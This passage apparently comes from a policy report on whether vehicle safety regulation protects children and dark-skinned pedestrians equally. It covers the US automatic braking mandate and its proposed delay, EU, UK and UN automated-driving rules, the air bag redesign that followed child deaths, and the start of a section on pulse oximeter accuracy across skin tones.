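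About 970 individuals commented on the rule to NHTSA, and many of those who supported it described children, people with dark skin and people using wheelchairs or other mobility aids as particularly vulnerable. Of these groups, the final standard has a mannequin only for children.

The specifications for both mannequins are in a separate regulation, 49 CFR part 596. They cover size, posture, leg movement, visual appearance and how strongly the mannequin reflects radar. For radar, NHTSA adopted the limits in ISO 19206-2, an international standard for dummy pedestrians, and averages readings taken at three heights to reduce noise. Two laboratories testing the same car need this precision to get the same result, but it also means that a pass applies only to these particular mannequins. No test in FMVSS 127 varies the mannequin's skin tone or clothing, so a car could stop every time for the standard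 adult and do worse with someone whose coat or skin reflects a different amount of light.

Many of the standard's test conditions use the word "any": any speed from 10 to 60 km/h, any temperature from 0 to 40 °C, any phase of the moon. In US vehicle standards, "any" means that NHTSA may test at one value of its choice, while the maker must be ready for all of them. A future version could treat appearance the same way, letting NHTSA choose either mannequin in every scenario, in any of several skin tones and outfits. NHTSA would need few extra runs, though makers would have to do more testing of their own. US law requires vehicle standards to be objective, so the rule would have to define each skin tone by a measurement, such as the share of light that the material reflects.

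A pass-or-fail test would still be poor at detecting differences as small as those in the skin-tone studies. Suppose a car avoids a light-toned mannequin in 99 percent of runs and a dark-toned one in 95 percent. With one run for each, it would pass both about 94 percent of the time, and the gap would go unnoticed. The test would catch a car that failed badly with one group, which is the most dangerous case, but measuring a modest gap would take hundreds of runs.

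### The fight over the deadline

Carmakers have opposed the standard since NHTSA issued it. In June 2024 they petitioned the agency to reconsider it. That November, NHTSA corrected an error in the child test, clarified the rules on warning signals and denied the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. The next month, the court suspended the case at the government's request while the Department of Transportation reconsidered the rule. Harris and colleagues reported that the case was still suspended in April 2026.

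On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate by two years, to September 2031 for most makers and September 2032 for small ones. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published, and the 2029 date stands until the agency makes a final decision, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes the extension as done.

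NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". The agency said that in preliminary tests, systems on 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. In 2024, under the previous administration, NHTSA had written that performance improved dramatically between the 2020 and 2023 models. Both statements could be true if progress slowed after the 2023 models, but the announcement includes no figures from the new tests.

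The child test takes place in daylight at no more than 50 km/h, so neither of the stated problems clearly applies to it, but the delay would postpone it too. NHTSA could instead keep the 2029 date for the daylight pedestrian tests and give manufacturers until 2031 for the rest. It proposed a similar staggered timetable in 2023, with an extra year for some of the tests in darkness, but dropped it when it gave manufacturers five years for everything.

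Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, points out that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The 90 percent figure is weaker support than it seems, because the 2023 tests showed that having a system is very different from meeting this standard. The group also finds it odd that the government is delaying a braking rule while speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which depend on automatic braking.

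Consumer ratings could fill part of the gap, but they are also delayed. NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian braking to its ratings for the 2026 model year but postponed this to 2027 after carmakers asked for more time (Shepardson, 2025). Ratings may also have less influence on pedestrian braking than on other safety features. NHTSA noted in 2024 that pedestrian braking protects someone outside the car, so it was unclear whether buyer demand would spread it as quickly as braking that protects the people inside.

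## Rules for automated driving in Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

The US braking standard tests every car in the same few situations. Rules for self-driving vehicles have to cover far more situations, so they rely heavily on the manufacturer's own evidence. In Europe, an authority reviews that evidence before the vehicle goes into service. The European Union's rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains draft principles for deciding which vehicles are safe enough. The United Nations adopted global rules in June 2026.

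Rules for automated driving could protect children or dark-skinned pedestrians by forbidding a vehicle to choose whom to hit, requiring care around vulnerable road users (those with no vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians and cyclists), or requiring someone to measure results for each group. The table quotes the main provisions. Several require care, but none requires anyone to measure results by group.

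| Text | Operative words | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, emergencies | No "weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" | Ban on choosing whom to hit |
| EU regulation, emergencies | "The vulnerability of road users involved should be taken into account" | General duty toward vulnerable road users |
| EU regulation, automated parking | "Special attention" to avoiding "children and prams" | General duty that names children |
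| British draft, principle 6 | Avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users" | General duty toward every group |
| British draft, principle 7 | Be "considerate" around "children, older adults and disabled people", among others | General duty that names children |
| British draft, monitoring | "monitor and assess the general performance" of self-driving vehicles | Duty to measure, but not by group |
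| UN regulation | Safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver" | General duty toward everyone |

### The ban on weighing one life against another

The ban came from Germany, where a government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that software must not distinguish between possible victims of an unavoidable accident by features such as age or sex. According to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the commission's report was influenced by the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway tram from several people towards one, and paved the way for Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving. The act forbids a vehicle to weigh people by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one or another of them. The EU regulation has almost the same rule and adds that the vehicle must not put its passengers' lives ahead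 of those of people outside.

A car can obey this ban and still hit more children because it more often fails to detect them. Suppose it comes upon an adult too late to stop and can swerve into the next lane, where a child is standing. If the detector has missed the child, the software registers one adult and an empty lane, so the car swerves and hits the child. The car has still obeyed the ban because it did not weight anyone by age. With the miss rates in the earlier invented example, 40 percent for children and 10 percent for adults, a child standing in the next lane would be four times as likely as an adult to be hit in this way.

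The ban also lets manufacturers reduce the gap, because it applies only to an "unavoidable alternative risk to human life". A car may therefore slow down when it recognises a child. A developer may give errors on dark-skinned people more weight in training, as Wilson and colleagues did, because that is not a choice between lives in an emergency.

The rules are less clear once the emergency has begun. The vehicle should then take vulnerability into account, and a small child may be more likely than an adult to die in the same impact. This duty conflicts with the ban if vulnerability includes having a small body, but not if it only means being outside a vehicle. The regulation defines neither "vulnerability" nor "personal characteristics".

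### What an EU approval authority checks

The EU regulation covers fully automated vehicles in defined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. To approve one, an authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system (its procedures for finding and fixing hazards throughout the vehicle's life), reviews its evidence and runs or witnesses a minimum set of tests. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk". The regulation counts missed detections as a source of such risk, but it defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a human-driven vehicle.

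An overall comparison can hide a worse result for one group, just as an overall miss rate can. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people, five of them children, and automated vehicles would kill 50 over the same number of hours, ten of them children. The overall risk would halve, but the risk to children would double. A footnote in the regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which also combines deaths from all groups. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

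A second requirement is more useful for children because the manufacturer must show that the vehicle does not increase risk in any safety-relevant scenario, and a child running out from behind parked cars could be one. The manufacturer has to generate scenarios for reasonably foreseeable dangers, and the authority can ask for additional tests, so it could already demand separate evidence about children. Skin tone is harder to cover with scenarios because no traffic situation involves only dark-skinned people, though a test of a pedestrian crossing at night could use mannequins of several skin tones.

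The compulsory tests give the authority more discretion. The European Transport Safety Council complained that an earlier draft tested vehicles mainly against other vehicles and covered pedestrians and cyclists in cities too little. The adopted version includes pedestrian targets that stand in the road, cross it, walk along it and swerve within the lane, but it does not specify a child-sized target. The authority may vary the type of target and use tests from Euro NCAP, which include a child stepping out from behind parked cars. One authority could therefore test with a child mannequin while another approved a similar vehicle without one.

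The treatment of hidden pedestrians probably matters more. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who is in clear view and crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If the pedestrian is hidden, the vehicle only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. If a child emerges from behind a parked car, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h could therefore hit the child at 30 km/h and still meet this minimum. The US braking standard allows no contact at 50 km/h in its own test with a child and parked cars.

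Another provision, on road users who move into the vehicle's lane, applies only if they were visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers one metre in that time. An adult behind a parked car may be visible over the bonnet for that whole metre, while a small child is not. Both provisions give small children less protection, although neither mentions age.

The regulation also requires the vehicle to drive at a safe speed and anticipate pedestrians hidden from view. It does not specify how much the vehicle should slow down beside parked cars, so that depends on what the manufacturer proposes and the authority accepts.

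### Automated parking and the smallest pedestrian

In automated valet parking, a car drives itself to and from a parking space. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to sell unlimited numbers of cars with this feature. Other fully automated vehicles can still use an approval scheme that exempts them from certain rules, but the scheme covers at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year.

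The parking tests come close to measuring how well a car detects small children. In one, the car must stop for the "smallest relevant object" at up to eight positions, such as just past a bend or at the bottom of a ramp. But the regulation defines that object as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies it. A manufacturer whose system could detect a standing five-year-old but not a toddler sitting on the ground could specify the five-year-old and pass.

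The approval authority has some ways to prevent this. The car must avoid all collisions with road users in its path. The authority sets the pass criteria, can demand more scenarios, and could reject a smallest object that was too big. A fixed minimum, such as a mannequin the size of a crawling toddler, would be simpler and would make manufacturers' results comparable.

### What EU manufacturers report afterwards

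Once a vehicle is in service, its manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay of serious events, such as a collision in which someone needs medical assistance. It also reports every year on its vehicles' safety, with totals per hour or kilometre. The US reporting rules lack such a measure of time or distance. But the totals are for each vehicle type, and the list of reportable events has no category for a pedestrian's age or appearance. Authorities can request the underlying data, which may include video.

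Authorities would at first learn little from breaking the annual figures down by group. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 50,000 miles in their first year and hit and injured pedestrians at Waymo's reported rate, they would have about two such crashes. Authorities would learn more from how often vehicles detected children late or braked hard for them, because those events are more common than injuries.

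### Expert advice on unequal risk, and the limits of the AI Act

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended a stricter test: no category of road user should face a greater risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. It also recommended that vehicles behave differently around some road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, if necessary to give them the same protection as others. The invented fleet that killed fewer people but more children would fail this test if children counted as a category. But the group's examples mostly grouped people by how they travel, such as on foot or by bicycle.

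The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training and test data for biases "likely to affect the health and safety of persons". The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people affected. A manufacturer whose training photographs included very few children would struggle to meet this requirement.

But the duty does not apply directly to vehicles covered by type approval. The Act exempts them from nearly all its requirements for high-risk systems because they already have their own safety legislation. The European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. A car maker would have to check its data for bias only if the Commission added that duty to the type-approval rules. The main regulation on automated driving predates the Act. The Commission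 amended it in March 2026, but said it did so to allow large-scale automated parking and keep EU definitions in line with UN ones.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, the Secretary of State for Transport can authorise a vehicle that is able to drive itself safely and legally. The minister must judge safety with particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The Act requires these principles to aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The government expects the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government's consultation on the draft statement closed on 9 September 2026.

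The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, asked whether a self-driving vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. Respondents were divided, so the Commissions recommended leaving the choice to the minister. The draft sets the standard at the careful and competent driver. The UK government considers this higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

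This comparison does not guarantee equal protection for children. Careful drivers also have trouble seeing a child behind a parked car, so a vehicle could match them and still detect children later than adults. But careful drivers make up for this by slowing down near schools. The standard would protect children better if the minister required the same caution from vehicles than if the comparison covered only reaction times.

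The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argued that early fleets will be too small to provide statistically significant results, that risk varies between roads, and that collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. These objections apply even more strongly to collision targets for children or dark-skinned people, because the numbers would be smaller. They apply much less to track tests and simulation, which can measure how often a vehicle fails to detect these pedestrians without anyone being hit. The government already plans to use both kinds of evidence at authorisation.

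### How the British principles treat groups

The government originally promised a principle on equality and fairness. According to notes published with the bill and cited by the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS, 2024), the principle was meant to ensure that automated vehicles do not adversely affect vulnerable road users. A 2025 call for evidence proposed a principle based on outcomes for different groups, such as cyclists and pedestrians, and most respondents supported it.

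The 2026 draft has no principle with that name. Its sixth principle is that vehicles should improve road safety "for all" and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. This is weaker than the government's explanation that safety overall should not improve at the expense of any group. The word "disproportionate" implies that some increase might be acceptable, and the draft does not include a way to decide how much.

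The principle could also allow a large gap if nobody's risk rose. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 adults and 20 children over a certain distance, and self-driving vehicles would injure 10 adults and 16 children over the same distance. The risk would fall by 90 percent for adults and 20 percent for children. Children would make up more than 60 percent of the injured, up from 17 percent, even though they would be safer than with human drivers.

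Under the seventh principle, vehicles should be considerate around the people most at risk in a collision, including children. Dark-skinned pedestrians are not listed, and it is hard to argue that the principle covers them, because dark skin does not make an impact more dangerous. They would have to rely on the words "any group" in the sixth principle. Under the draft, data should also be representative of British roads and drivers, but this does not extend to the pedestrians in a manufacturer's data.

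Monitoring could indirectly require figures for each group. The Act requires the minister to report every year on how self-driving vehicles perform, including whether their performance is consistent with the principles. It would be difficult to establish that no group faced a disproportionate increase in risk without such figures. But the draft doesn't list the groups or the data that manufacturers would have to supply, and the government is still developing its approach to monitoring.

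The Law Commissions recommended in 2022 that a company seeking authorisation for an automated vehicle should submit an equality impact assessment with its safety case. Such an assessment could show that the vehicle's detection system often missed children, before the vehicle carried passengers. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, considered fairness, safety and data privacy crucial to public trust. The draft principles do not require an equality assessment, though the government plans a separate consultation on how authorisation will work.

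### The public sector equality duty

Equality law may already require some of this checking. Under the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. This public sector equality duty covers age and race, which the Act defines to include colour. The duty applies to the transport minister, who must therefore consider how the principles, and probably each authorisation, would affect children and dark-skinned people.

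The duty requires an authority to consider the effects and does not forbid a gap, but a court can examine whether the authority made a serious effort to look for one. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by using face recognition without taking reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court did not accept this as a reason not to check.

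By the same reasoning, a minister who authorised a vehicle without asking about its miss rates by skin tone could face a legal challenge. The research on detectors would make it hard to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. Still, the duty falls on the minister, not the manufacturer, and a court might accept less than a full set of figures by group. A clear requirement in the authorisation rules would settle the matter without a lawsuit.

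### The United Nations regulation

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its framework for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It has two versions because countries approve vehicles differently. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. The UK government expected it to come into force in early 2027 and wants British rules to match it. The other version, a global technical regulation, also suits countries that use self-certification, such as the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each participating country is expected to start incorporating some or all of this version into national law, but can notify the UN that it is unable to do so.

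Both versions rely on three main tools. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, and that any simulations they use must meet strict credibility standards. Manufacturers must also submit a safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles in service. One of the leaders of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that the rules depend more on these tools than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly contrasts this approach with one based on explicit performance metrics.

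A safety case could include separate evidence about children or dark-skinned people. For example, a manufacturer might use test results to support a claim that its vehicle detects children in time to stop at every speed it uses near schools. But unless the assessor asked for a breakdown, the manufacturer could also make a single claim about pedestrians and support it with an average. NHTSA's outline of the draft covers driving, users, management, testing, the safety case and monitoring, but mentions neither a breakdown by group nor a separate duty toward vulnerable road users.

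In May 2026, experts discussed whether the draft's definition of "other road user" should include animals, and noted that an annex already listed animals' behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That annex would be a natural place to describe how children move differently from adults. It would help less with skin tone, which affects how a person appears to a camera but not how they move.

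Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that the comparison with a competent and careful driver was insufficient without objective ways to measure it. It also warned that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decided whether its vehicle was safe enough. This is a particular risk in the United States, where no authority approves a vehicle before sale. A type-approval authority can refuse a safety case that leaves out children, but its staff must think to check for them.

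In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, the group also found strong support for a more concrete requirement, a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. Fifty-nine percent supported it strongly and 20 percent somewhat. The group did not ask respondents about separate results for different kinds of people. But a vision test would have to include people of some size and appearance, so its designers could score children and adults separately with little extra work.

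## Air bags and separate limits for children and small adults

In the 1990s, frontal air bags saved thousands of adults but killed dozens of children. NHTSA had approved them based on tests with a single dummy, which represented an average-sized man. In response to the deaths, NHTSA added dummies of an infant, two young children and a small woman, and set separate injury limits for each. This is the closest US precedent for a vehicle standard that protects groups separately.

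### A test with an unbelted man

In 1984 the Department of Transportation required new cars to protect occupants in frontal crashes without any action on their part. According to NHTSA, the department was thinking especially of people who did not wear seat belts, then the great majority. Carmakers had to show that a dummy in a car crashing into a barrier at up to 30 mph (48 km/h) stayed within limits for head and chest injury, both belted and unbelted. The dummy weighed 78 kg and represented a man of average size.

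The unbelted test was harder to pass, so designers concentrated on it. An unbelted man keeps moving forward at the car's original speed, and the bag has to fill before he reaches the steering wheel or dashboard. The bag's force is greatest as it bursts through its cover, and anyone already leaning against the cover takes that force in the head, neck or chest.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) reports that air bags had killed 158 people by April 2000: 92 children, 60 drivers and 6 adult passengers. Investigators were still examining another 38 deaths. Most of the confirmed deaths happened in fairly slow crashes that the victims would probably have survived without an air bag. Eighteen of the children were infants in rear-facing seats, which hold the head close to the dashboard. Nearly all the other 74 were unrestrained or wrongly restrained,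 and most slid forward when the driver braked.

NHTSA stressed that the victims' common factor was their closeness to the bag, not their age, sex or height. But age and height affect who ends up close. Short drivers sit nearer the wheel, and 10 of the 21 drivers known to have died by February 1997 were no taller than 5 feet 2 inches (157 cm).

Over the same period, air bags had saved an estimated 5,303 people, or about 34 for each person they killed. The ratio was much higher on the driver's side, where the bags saved 4,496 people and killed 60 (75 to one), than on the passenger's side, where they saved 807 and killed 98 (eight to one). Young children apparently did not benefit at all, since NHTSA found no sign that switching the bag off for them would lead to more deaths.

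The standard allowed gentler bags. Carmakers had tested bags with two levels of inflation in the 1970s, partly to protect children who were too close to the bag, and the government had listed such designs in 1984. But a maker only had to prove that its car protected a man sitting in the normal position, so a bag capable of killing a child could still pass.

### Weaker bags in 1997

The quickest remedy was depowering, which meant making the air bags inflate less forcefully. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (March 1997) temporarily let carmakers replace the crash test with unbelted dummies with a sled test, in which a platform carrying the car slows from 30 mph in a fixed pattern without hitting anything. NHTSA later estimated that the sled test was about as demanding as a 22 mph barrier crash, which involves little more than half the energy of a 30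 mph one.

A car could pass the new test without an air bag under the pattern that carmakers first proposed. Even under a harsher pattern, one car without an air bag stayed within the existing head and chest limits, so NHTSA added limits on neck forces that a car could not meet without an air bag.

Carmakers expected to reduce the power of their air bags by 20 to 35 percent on average. NHTSA estimated that if all of one year's new vehicles had air bags, the bags would kill 140 children over the vehicles' lifetimes at the existing death rate. The table shows the effects NHTSA expected from reducing the bags' power by up to 35 percent.

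| Group | Estimated effect of weaker bags |
|---|---|
| Children | 47 saved |
| Drivers too close to the bag | Most of 25 saved |
| Adult passengers too close to the bag | Almost all of 7 saved |
| Adult passengers wearing belts | 4 to 22 saved |
| Other teenage and adult passengers | 34 to 280 fewer saved |
| Other drivers | 16 to 151 fewer saved |

Weaker bags would therefore save at most about 100 people and cause between 50 and 431 deaths, mostly of people not wearing seat belts. Carmakers disputed these figures. Their trade association estimated that weaker bags would save 215 to 330 small, unbelted drivers, but NHTSA found far fewer air bag deaths than that in its crash records.

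NHTSA went ahead while accepting that the change might cause more deaths than it prevented. It argued that a safety device should not kill people in crashes they would otherwise survive, and that young children, unlike unbelted adults, cannot judge the risk or protect themselves. It also feared that the public would turn against air bags if they kept killing children, which could lead to more deaths in the long run. This last argument is about total deaths, but the first two would justify protecting children even if total deaths rose.

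The Parents' Coalition for Air Bag Warnings objected that NHTSA could save the children without that sacrifice. It wanted on-off switches and air bags that fired only in harder crashes. The Center for Auto Safety also urged NHTSA to consider a higher firing threshold first. NHTSA replied that makers were already free to raise the threshold and that depowering would be faster for many models. NHTSA was probably right that depowering would be faster, but makers had been free to raise the threshold for years while children were dying.

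### What happened after the redesign

Early data did not show the feared loss of adult lives. In 2000 NHTSA reported that cars from the 1998 and 1999 model years appeared to protect people in frontal crashes as well as earlier cars did, although it had only about two years of data. The rate of deaths caused by air bags fell by 66 percent, from 1.43 per million registered vehicles for 1996 and 1997 models to 0.48 for 1998 models, over each group's first 27 months on the road.

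Weaker bags explain only part of that fall. NHTSA's warnings and press coverage had also persuaded many parents to put children in the back. In the government's database of fatal crashes, about 70 percent of infants and toddlers in cars with passenger air bags were in the back seat in 1995, and 90 percent were in 1999. The share in the front therefore fell by two-thirds, which could account for much of the drop in child deaths even without any change to the bags.

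Makers also weakened their bags less than NHTSA had expected. On average, pressure built up 22 percent more slowly on the driver's side and 14 percent more slowly on the passenger's side. According to NHTSA, some makers also reduced the bags' volume or moved them further from the occupants. In NHTSA's tests, the redesigned bags typically still passed the old 30 mph test with the average man, by about the same margin as before. Some of the earlier bags had evidently been more dangerous to children than they needed to be to pass the test, so the test was only part of the cause.

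### New dummies and their limits

In 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to improve protection for people of different sizes while minimising the risk to children and others from air bags. The resulting rule, issued in May 2000, changed FMVSS 208, the federal standard for protecting people inside the car. It added dummies representing a one-year-old, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman. The small-woman dummy weighs 50 kg and is at the 5th percentile, meaning about 95 percent of women are larger. Large carmakers had to meet the rule in a fifth of their new cars from September 2003 and in all of them from September 2006.

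Smaller bodies tolerate less force, so each dummy has its own limits. The table compares the limits that the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) sets for the dummies representing the two youngest children and the small woman. The children's limits apply when a manufacturer chooses to show that the air bag inflates gently, and the woman's apply in crash tests.

| Measure | One-year-old | Three-year-old | Small woman |
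|---|---|---|---|
| Head injury criterion | 390 | 570 | 700 |
| Chest acceleration | 50 g | 55 g | 60 g |
| Chest compression | No limit | 34 mm | 52 mm |
| Force stretching the neck | 780 N | 1,130 N | 2,620 N |
| Force compressing the neck | 960 N | 1,380 N | 2,520 N |
| Combined neck score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The head injury criterion combines how hard the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts:

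HIC = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (average acceleration between *t*₁ and *t*₂)^2.5

Acceleration is in multiples of gravity (g) and time in seconds. Testers use whichever interval of up to 15 milliseconds gives the highest result. If the acceleration were constant for the full 15 milliseconds, the limits would allow about 58 g for the one-year-old, 68 g for the three-year-old and 74 g for the woman.

The neck score adds the force along the neck, *F*, to the bending effect at the top of the neck, *M*, after dividing each by a critical value for that dummy:

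neck score = *F* / *F*c + *M* / *M*c

Suppose an air bag stretches the neck with a force of 700 newtons and bends it backwards with a moment of 10 newton metres. The score is 0.31 for the small woman, 0.70 for the three-year-old and 1.07 for the one-year-old. The load passes easily for the woman but fails for the one-year-old, even though 700 newtons is below the one-year-old's separate limit on stretching force.

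### Switching the bag off or inflating it gently

For each child dummy, makers can choose between two main ways to comply. With suppression, a sensor, often a weight sensor, switches the passenger air bag off when a child is in the seat. With low-risk deployment, the bag inflates gently enough to keep the child within the injury limits.

The air bag must be off for the child dummies, because it could injure a child whom the sensor misclassifies as an adult. It must be on for the small-woman dummy, since a woman misclassified as a child would lose its protection. Testers move the car seat to its forward, middle and rear positions, and try infant seats with the handle up or down, the sunshade open or closed, and a blanket over the top. They also test unrestrained child dummies in several postures, including kneeling and standing.

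To test low-risk deployment for older children, testers put a child dummy against the dashboard, where hard braking could throw an unrestrained child, and fire the air bag. On the driver's side, they put a dummy of a small woman against the steering wheel. NHTSA estimated that perfectly reliable suppression and low-risk deployment would have prevented 95 percent of the known air bag deaths in low-speed crashes.

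The tests still left gaps in body size and crash speed. In 2000 NHTSA had no suitable dummy for children aged 7 to 12, who are between the six-year-old and small-woman dummies in size. A bag with several levels of inflation had to pass the gentle test at the levels it would use in crashes of up to 26 km/h, but the unbelted crash test began at 32 km/h. Carmakers had argued that sensors could not switch between gentle and forceful inflation at one exact speed.

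### The dispute over the unbelted test speed

The 2000 rule replaced the sled test with a new unbelted crash test, using dummies of both an average man and a small woman. Consumer and safety groups wanted a top speed of 30 mph, as in the original standard. Carmakers, air bag suppliers, an insurers' safety organisation and the NTSB wanted 25 mph (40 km/h), because a higher speed might force carmakers to make air bags more powerful again.

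A crash at 30 mph has 44 percent more energy than one at 25 mph. NHTSA estimated that between 248 and 413 more people could die each year if carmakers did only the minimum needed to pass a test at the lower speed. Its tests showed that most existing cars could already protect the average man at 30 mph, so protecting him alone at that speed would not have required stronger bags.

Protecting the small woman made the problem harder. Her seat is as far forward as it will go, so the bag has to reach her sooner, and in a 30 mph crash it has to inflate very quickly. If a carmaker used the bag's first level of inflation to do this, the bag would also inflate more forcefully in slow crashes, when a child might be against the dashboard. In comments reproduced by NHTSA, carmakers reported a 50 percent failure rate in the few tests that had been run. Ford reported difficulty meeting the limits for both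 dummies even in a 2000 Taurus with its latest equipment.

NHTSA chose 25 mph. It thought manufacturers were unlikely to make air bags that only just met the minimum requirement, since existing bags far exceeded it and weaker ones would save little money. Where the evidence was uncertain, it preferred to protect the people whom air bags had harmed most. It called the speed an interim decision and planned several years of research before a final one, but 25 mph was still the limit in the 2016 Code of Federal Regulations.

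The rule raised the top crash-test speed for belted dummies to 35 mph (56 km/h), but at first only for the dummy representing an average man. NHTSA said it had too little data to require the same for the small-woman dummy. It later added that requirement, and all large makers' new cars had to comply by September 2012, two years after the deadline for the average-man dummy.

### Women and the choice of dummy

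A dummy modeled on a small woman is sensible for testing air bags, because short drivers sit close to the wheel. But it poorly represents most women, who are much larger. A dummy modeled on the average man can't represent them either, since women's bodies differ from men's in size, shape, and how they move during a crash.

In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) reports that most but not all car models protect men better than women against whiplash, a neck injury common in rear-end collisions. The study tested dummies of an average woman and an average man at 16 km/h in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. The two dummies moved in noticeably different ways, and Svensson concludes that results from one sex are inadequate for predicting the other's. Tests of two seats at one speed cannot show how large the problem is across all cars, but records of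 real crashes had already shown that women and men fared differently in these seats, which suggests that the difference also matters outside the laboratory.

Svensson adds that regulators and consumer ratings still use the average man to represent the average adult. In September 2026, *America needs fat dummies* (2026), a podcast episode on car safety, made the same criticism of US federal crash tests, saying that they still relied on a male dummy 5 feet 9 inches (175 cm) tall. The episode's notes say that the tests neglect heavier, taller and older people and many women, among others, and that better dummies exist but cost more. The episode overlooks the dummy representing a small woman in FMVSS 208, but that dummy does not represent a woman of average size.

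### From air bags to pedestrian detection

Physical stand-ins also suit tests involving child pedestrians, and the automatic braking standard already uses a child mannequin. Air bag tests suggest that one child mannequin may not be enough. A toddler, a six-year-old and a twelve-year-old differ greatly in height, and a child may be crouching or sitting on the ground. Stand-ins also need to be kept up to date. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, a later rule with the same title, updates the list of child seats for the air bag tests.

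Air bag limits have to differ because an infant's neck tolerates less force than a woman's. For pedestrians, the car should avoid hitting anyone, so a regulator could adapt this approach by setting one performance threshold and requiring the car to meet it for each group. As with the dummies, a good result for adults could not make up for a failure with children.

NHTSA also used data on real deaths to check whether its remedy worked. Its investigators recorded the victims' ages, whether they were wearing belts and how close they were to the bag, which let the agency identify the cause and compare death rates before and after the redesign. Air bag deaths were fairly easy to recognise, because a child could die in a slow crash that left everyone else unhurt. When an autonomous car hits a pedestrian, the collision alone doesn't show whether the car failed to detect the person, so investigators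 would need the car's recordings as well as the person's age.

The comparison with air bags does not hold for skin tone. An air bag's effect on a person depends largely on physical properties such as size, weight and position, which engineers can build into a dummy. A camera responds to appearance, and there is no agreed stand-in for the range of human skin tones. Even if a regulator ordered mannequins in several shades, it would need evidence that detectors respond to the painted surface as they do to real skin. A detector trained on photographs of people might perform equally on every mannequin simply because all of them differ from those photographs. Equal results on the test track would then be weak evidence of how well it detects people with different skin tones on the street.

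## Pulse oximeters and proof of accuracy across skin tones

A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Many models read too high on dark skin. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, proposed that makers show their oximeters work about equally well on light and dark skin. The proposal covers how many people to test, how to measure their skin tone and how large a gap in accuracy to allow, all of which vehicle rules leave open. Makers would test on human volunteers, so they would not need artificial skin.

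### How pigment changes the reading

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs less red light when it is carrying oxygen. Oximeters use red light with a wavelength of 660 nanometres and infrared light at 940, according to *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial*. Each heartbeat pushes a little more blood into the finger, so the light that gets through pulses slightly. The device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part at each wavelength, then compares the two results:

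*R* = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

The oximeter converts *R* into oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, using a curve the maker derived from measurements on volunteers. A common textbook approximation is saturation = 110 − 25*R*, so an *R* of 0.6 gives 95 percent and 1.0 gives 85 percent.

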